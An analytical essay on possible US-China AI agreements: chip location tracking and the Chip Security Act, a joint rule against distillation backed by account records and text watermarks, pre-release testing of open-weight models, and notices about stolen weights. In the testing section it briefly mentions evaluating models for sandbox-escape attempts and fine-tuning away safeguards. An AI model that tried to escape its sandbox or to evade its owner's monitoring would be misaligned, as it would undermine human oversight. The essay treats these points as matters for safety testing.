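Chinese buyers may fear that a chip that sends data to an American server could also be controlled from one. In May 2025 Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. On 31 July, about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that would let an outsider control the chip. According to Tang (2025),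 in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could track its chips and disable them remotely, and also mentioned the lawmakers' call for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities were also sending companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. It is hard to tell whether the officials feared a backdoor or wanted to help Huawei. The regulator's case, as Tang describes it, relied on what Americans had said and not on a flaw that Chinese engineers had found.

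The fear had some basis, because some American policymakers and commentators did want chips with a "kill switch". Nvidia opposed the idea in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the customer manages. That distinction became less clear at the end of November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses signal delays to estimate where chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, out of roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world.

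The Chip Security Act would require such checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to include it in the final version on 3 December. Congress still had to pass that version.

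The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee would have accepted on-site audits, certificates from American companies or signal-delay checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says the act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the act does not require them, and a Chinese official would notice the difference.

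A joint agreement could ban remote shutdown and let Chinese engineers examine the tracking software. It could also limit what the chip reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that measures its distance from a landmark and reveals only that it is in a permitted area. This would keep the address of a Chinese data centre secret, though its owner would still have to trust hardware designed in the US.

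Another part of the defence bill would limit what American negotiators can offer. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and that it has provisions against remote access. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), so it does not seem ready to offer remote access in a deal. It could still offer H200s, but Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling them to China. If the act passes, a substantial offer of computing power may need Congress's agreement.

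### A shared rule on distillation

No government or researcher appears to have proposed a detailed joint rule on distillation. Such a rule would have to be narrower than the American complaints, because Beijing defends distillation. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* says the Chinese side now also argues that a ban would be an unfair trade practice.

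The rule could start with conduct that few companies would defend in public. It would forbid developers to open accounts under false names, buy access from resellers who do so, or return under another identity after a ban. It could also cap the number of answers a developer may collect for training without permission. A cap of 100,000 a year would allow experiments like the one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which used 10,750 examples. All three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 would have exceeded that cap, if most of the answers went into training. Developers could still distil open-weight models as the licences allow, pay for permission to distil closed ones, and use any model for ordinary work. American companies would have to follow the same rule.

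The cap would be difficult to enforce because a provider cannot see whether a customer trains a model on the answers it buys. It is easier to prove that a customer used a false identity.

The American companies would need to let an outsider check their account records. Publishing the records would expose customers' data and reveal how the companies catch distillers, but a neutral examiner could read them instead. When a company first suspected a distillation campaign, it would deposit a hash of the records with the examiner, who could later confirm that nobody had edited them. The examiner would report only whether one organisation controlled the accounts, how many answers it had collected and when. Chinese regulators could compare this report with the suspected developer's payments and training logs, which the American company cannot see.

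A watermark in the provider's answers could add statistical evidence. One way to make it is to bias the teacher slightly towards certain words, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Suppose a secret key marks half of all words as preferred at each step. A model that has never learned from the watermarked text should choose a preferred word about half the time. If it chooses g preferred words out of N, the strength of the evidence is:

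z = (g − N/2) ÷ √(N/4)

If 580 of 1,000 words are preferred words, z is about 5.1, which chance alone would produce about once in 5 million tests. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues reliably detected such a trace in open-weight students even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The provider could give the examiner the key before the suspect model came out, so that no one could choose a key afterwards to fit the result.

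A trace shows that the provider's text reached the student model but not how, since the developer may have got it from public websites or another distilled model. It would be fair to close accounts based on account records alone, but to require evidence of both the fraud and the training before either government imposed a serious penalty.

Providers can detect fake accounts within days or weeks if their defences work, but the alleged Alibaba campaign ran from April to June 2026. Outsiders can test the student model for a watermark only after its developer releases it, which may be another six months later. By then nobody can realistically remove what the model has learned. A regulator could still fine the developer or make it pay for a licence, and the US could suspend the developer's access to rented chips.

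### Tests before developers publish weights

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to compare ways of testing models before release. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) suggests focusing on open-weight models, because researchers anywhere can check whether a published model meets a standard. With closed models, a government would have to trust the other country's developers or get special access.

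Joint rules would need to specify which models to test. China's proposed export thresholds, such as 2 trillion parameters, are a possible starting point, but a smaller model can also be dangerous if its developer has trained it well for cyberattacks. The choice of models should therefore depend on a quick test of ability as well as on size. The full tests could cover attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons and attempts to escape from a sandbox. The governments would have to leave out political content because they disagree about it.

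The testers should also try to remove the safeguards, since some users will. OpenAI ran a similar test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk.

Each government would probably insist on testing its own companies' models. The two governments could agree on methods and pass marks but keep some of the questions secret, to stop developers from training on them and because questions about weapons are sensitive. The developer would register a hash of the weights it submitted. After publication, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the public file was the one the government had tested, and the other country could run its own tests on it.

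If a model failed, the developer would have to keep the weights private until it had fixed the problem. In the meantime, it could sell access through an API if the model was safe enough for that. China's draft export rules would also allow this. Agreeing on a pass mark would be harder if an equally dangerous model were already available, because holding back the new one would prevent little harm.

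The rules would have to apply to developers in both countries. If they applied only to Chinese companies, hackers could use an American open model instead, and Beijing would see the tests as a way to take customers from Alibaba and Moonshot. American companies would object to rules that applied only to them for the same reason. China could enforce the rules through its proposed export licences. The US has no equivalent because, according to The Wire China, the executive order of 2 June 2026 created only a voluntary system for testing high-risk models before release. Congress would probably have to pass a law before American negotiators could promise that every developer would comply, and a court might then have to decide whether publishing weights is protected speech.

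Developers in other countries would also remain free to publish untested models. This matters less for now because American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable models.

The other government would know within hours if a developer published an unregistered model, but it might need a month or more to find out that a registered model had passed a dishonest test. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 each came out roughly a month after the model's release. Penalties could not recall weights once they were published, so the tests would have to prevent most breaches in advance. If the developer had to wait two weeks before publication and give the other government's testers supervised access during that time, they might find a serious problem before the weights were released.

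### Notices about dangerous models and stolen weights

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September still has no public threshold for sending a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

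The governments could also use the channel before any such harm has occurred, if someone discovers that a published model is much more dangerous than its tests suggested or steals a closed model's weights. Stolen weights let the thief run the model without the owner's monitoring. In either case the notice would identify the model, describe what it can do and suggest defences. It could include a hash of the weights so that cloud companies could recognise the file, although a thief could defeat this by changing a single weight.

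A warning about a published model would be fairly easy to send, but one about stolen weights would be more sensitive, because the owner may want to hide the theft from investors and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it found out. If American officials suspected Chinese state hackers, they would be unlikely to tell Beijing everything they knew. They could still name the model and describe its dangerous abilities, which would help if a criminal group had the weights.

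The closest precedent for requiring governments to report stolen models is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires countries to report accidents whose radiation may cross a border. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl accident. A Swedish power station had detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. A stolen model, unlike radiation, leaves no easily detected signal, so a government that didn't report a theft might escape notice until someone used the model, and perhaps even after that.

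Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to withhold information about it, as it did with COVID-19. If she is right, the channel would be least reliable in major incidents, when it is most needed. That is a good reason to practise with small incidents, but it doesn't justify giving up on the channel. A missing warning would leave the other country no worse off than it is now, unless its officials had relaxed their own monitoring because they relied on the channel.

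### A small first step or a full package

A small first step could combine these wider notices with a comparison of test methods and a contact for reports of fake accounts. Neither government would have to change its chip rules, and each could stop without losing much if the other did not cooperate. But this would do nothing about China's shortage of computing power, so Chinese regulators would have little reason to crack down on distillation.

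In a full package, the US would license more computing power while China enforced the distillation rule, and both would test models before publication. Each government would have something to lose by breaking its promises. But the package would take much longer to negotiate, and a dispute over one part could stop the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that even under a severe common threat, rivals might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance.

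Some proposals would go further and restrict AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the US and China each run their own verification effort, using satellites and other intelligence, as in Cold War arms treaties. This avoids the need for a neutral inspector, but it would not reveal everything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI research needs relatively few chips and is harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes. The terms about accounts, licensed chips and published weights are easier to check because each involves records or files that people outside the developer can examine.

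The two governments could also reach a full package in stages. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who do not trust each other can divide a large exchange into small ones and test each other's good faith at little risk. In the earlier numerical example, the US lost 3 if it eased the chip controls and China did nothing in return. If the US eased them in six equal steps and stopped at the first breach, it would lose only 0.5.

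Stages also give China a reason to keep its promises. By cheating at one step it would save 0.5, but it would lose a net gain of about 0.33 from each later step. Cheating therefore costs more than it saves as long as at least two steps remain. Near the end it pays, and both governments can foresee this. The US would refuse to take the last steps, which would leave China with less to lose in the steps before them, and the whole exchange could unravel. An open-ended arrangement avoids this problem. If each step leads to another with probability q, China does better by complying when:

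0.33 × q ÷ (1 − q) > 0.5

This requires q to be above about 0.6.

The US and five other powers exchanged concessions with Iran in stages under their interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. Over six months, Iran diluted or converted its most highly enriched uranium and received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments, while international inspectors checked its compliance. This worked well enough to lead to a broader agreement in 2015. Staging had limited the early losses, but it could not make the policy last, and Trump withdrew the US from the broader agreement in 2018.

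Each step should last longer than it takes to discover a breach. If the US took a step every two months but needed six months to notice cheating, it would take three more steps in the meantime and lose about 2 instead of 0.5. This is another reason to start with rented chips, which American officials can count. The distillation rule is harder to fit into short steps, since evidence of a breach may not appear until the next model is released. But six-month steps would be slow for an industry in which developers release new flagship models about that often.

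The governments should have the tests working before the US licenses clusters large enough to train a flagship model, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is published. BIS could begin by licensing a modest cluster in Malaysia for one Chinese developer, with inspections and a three-month renewal. Its present rules allow this, though Congress could prohibit it.
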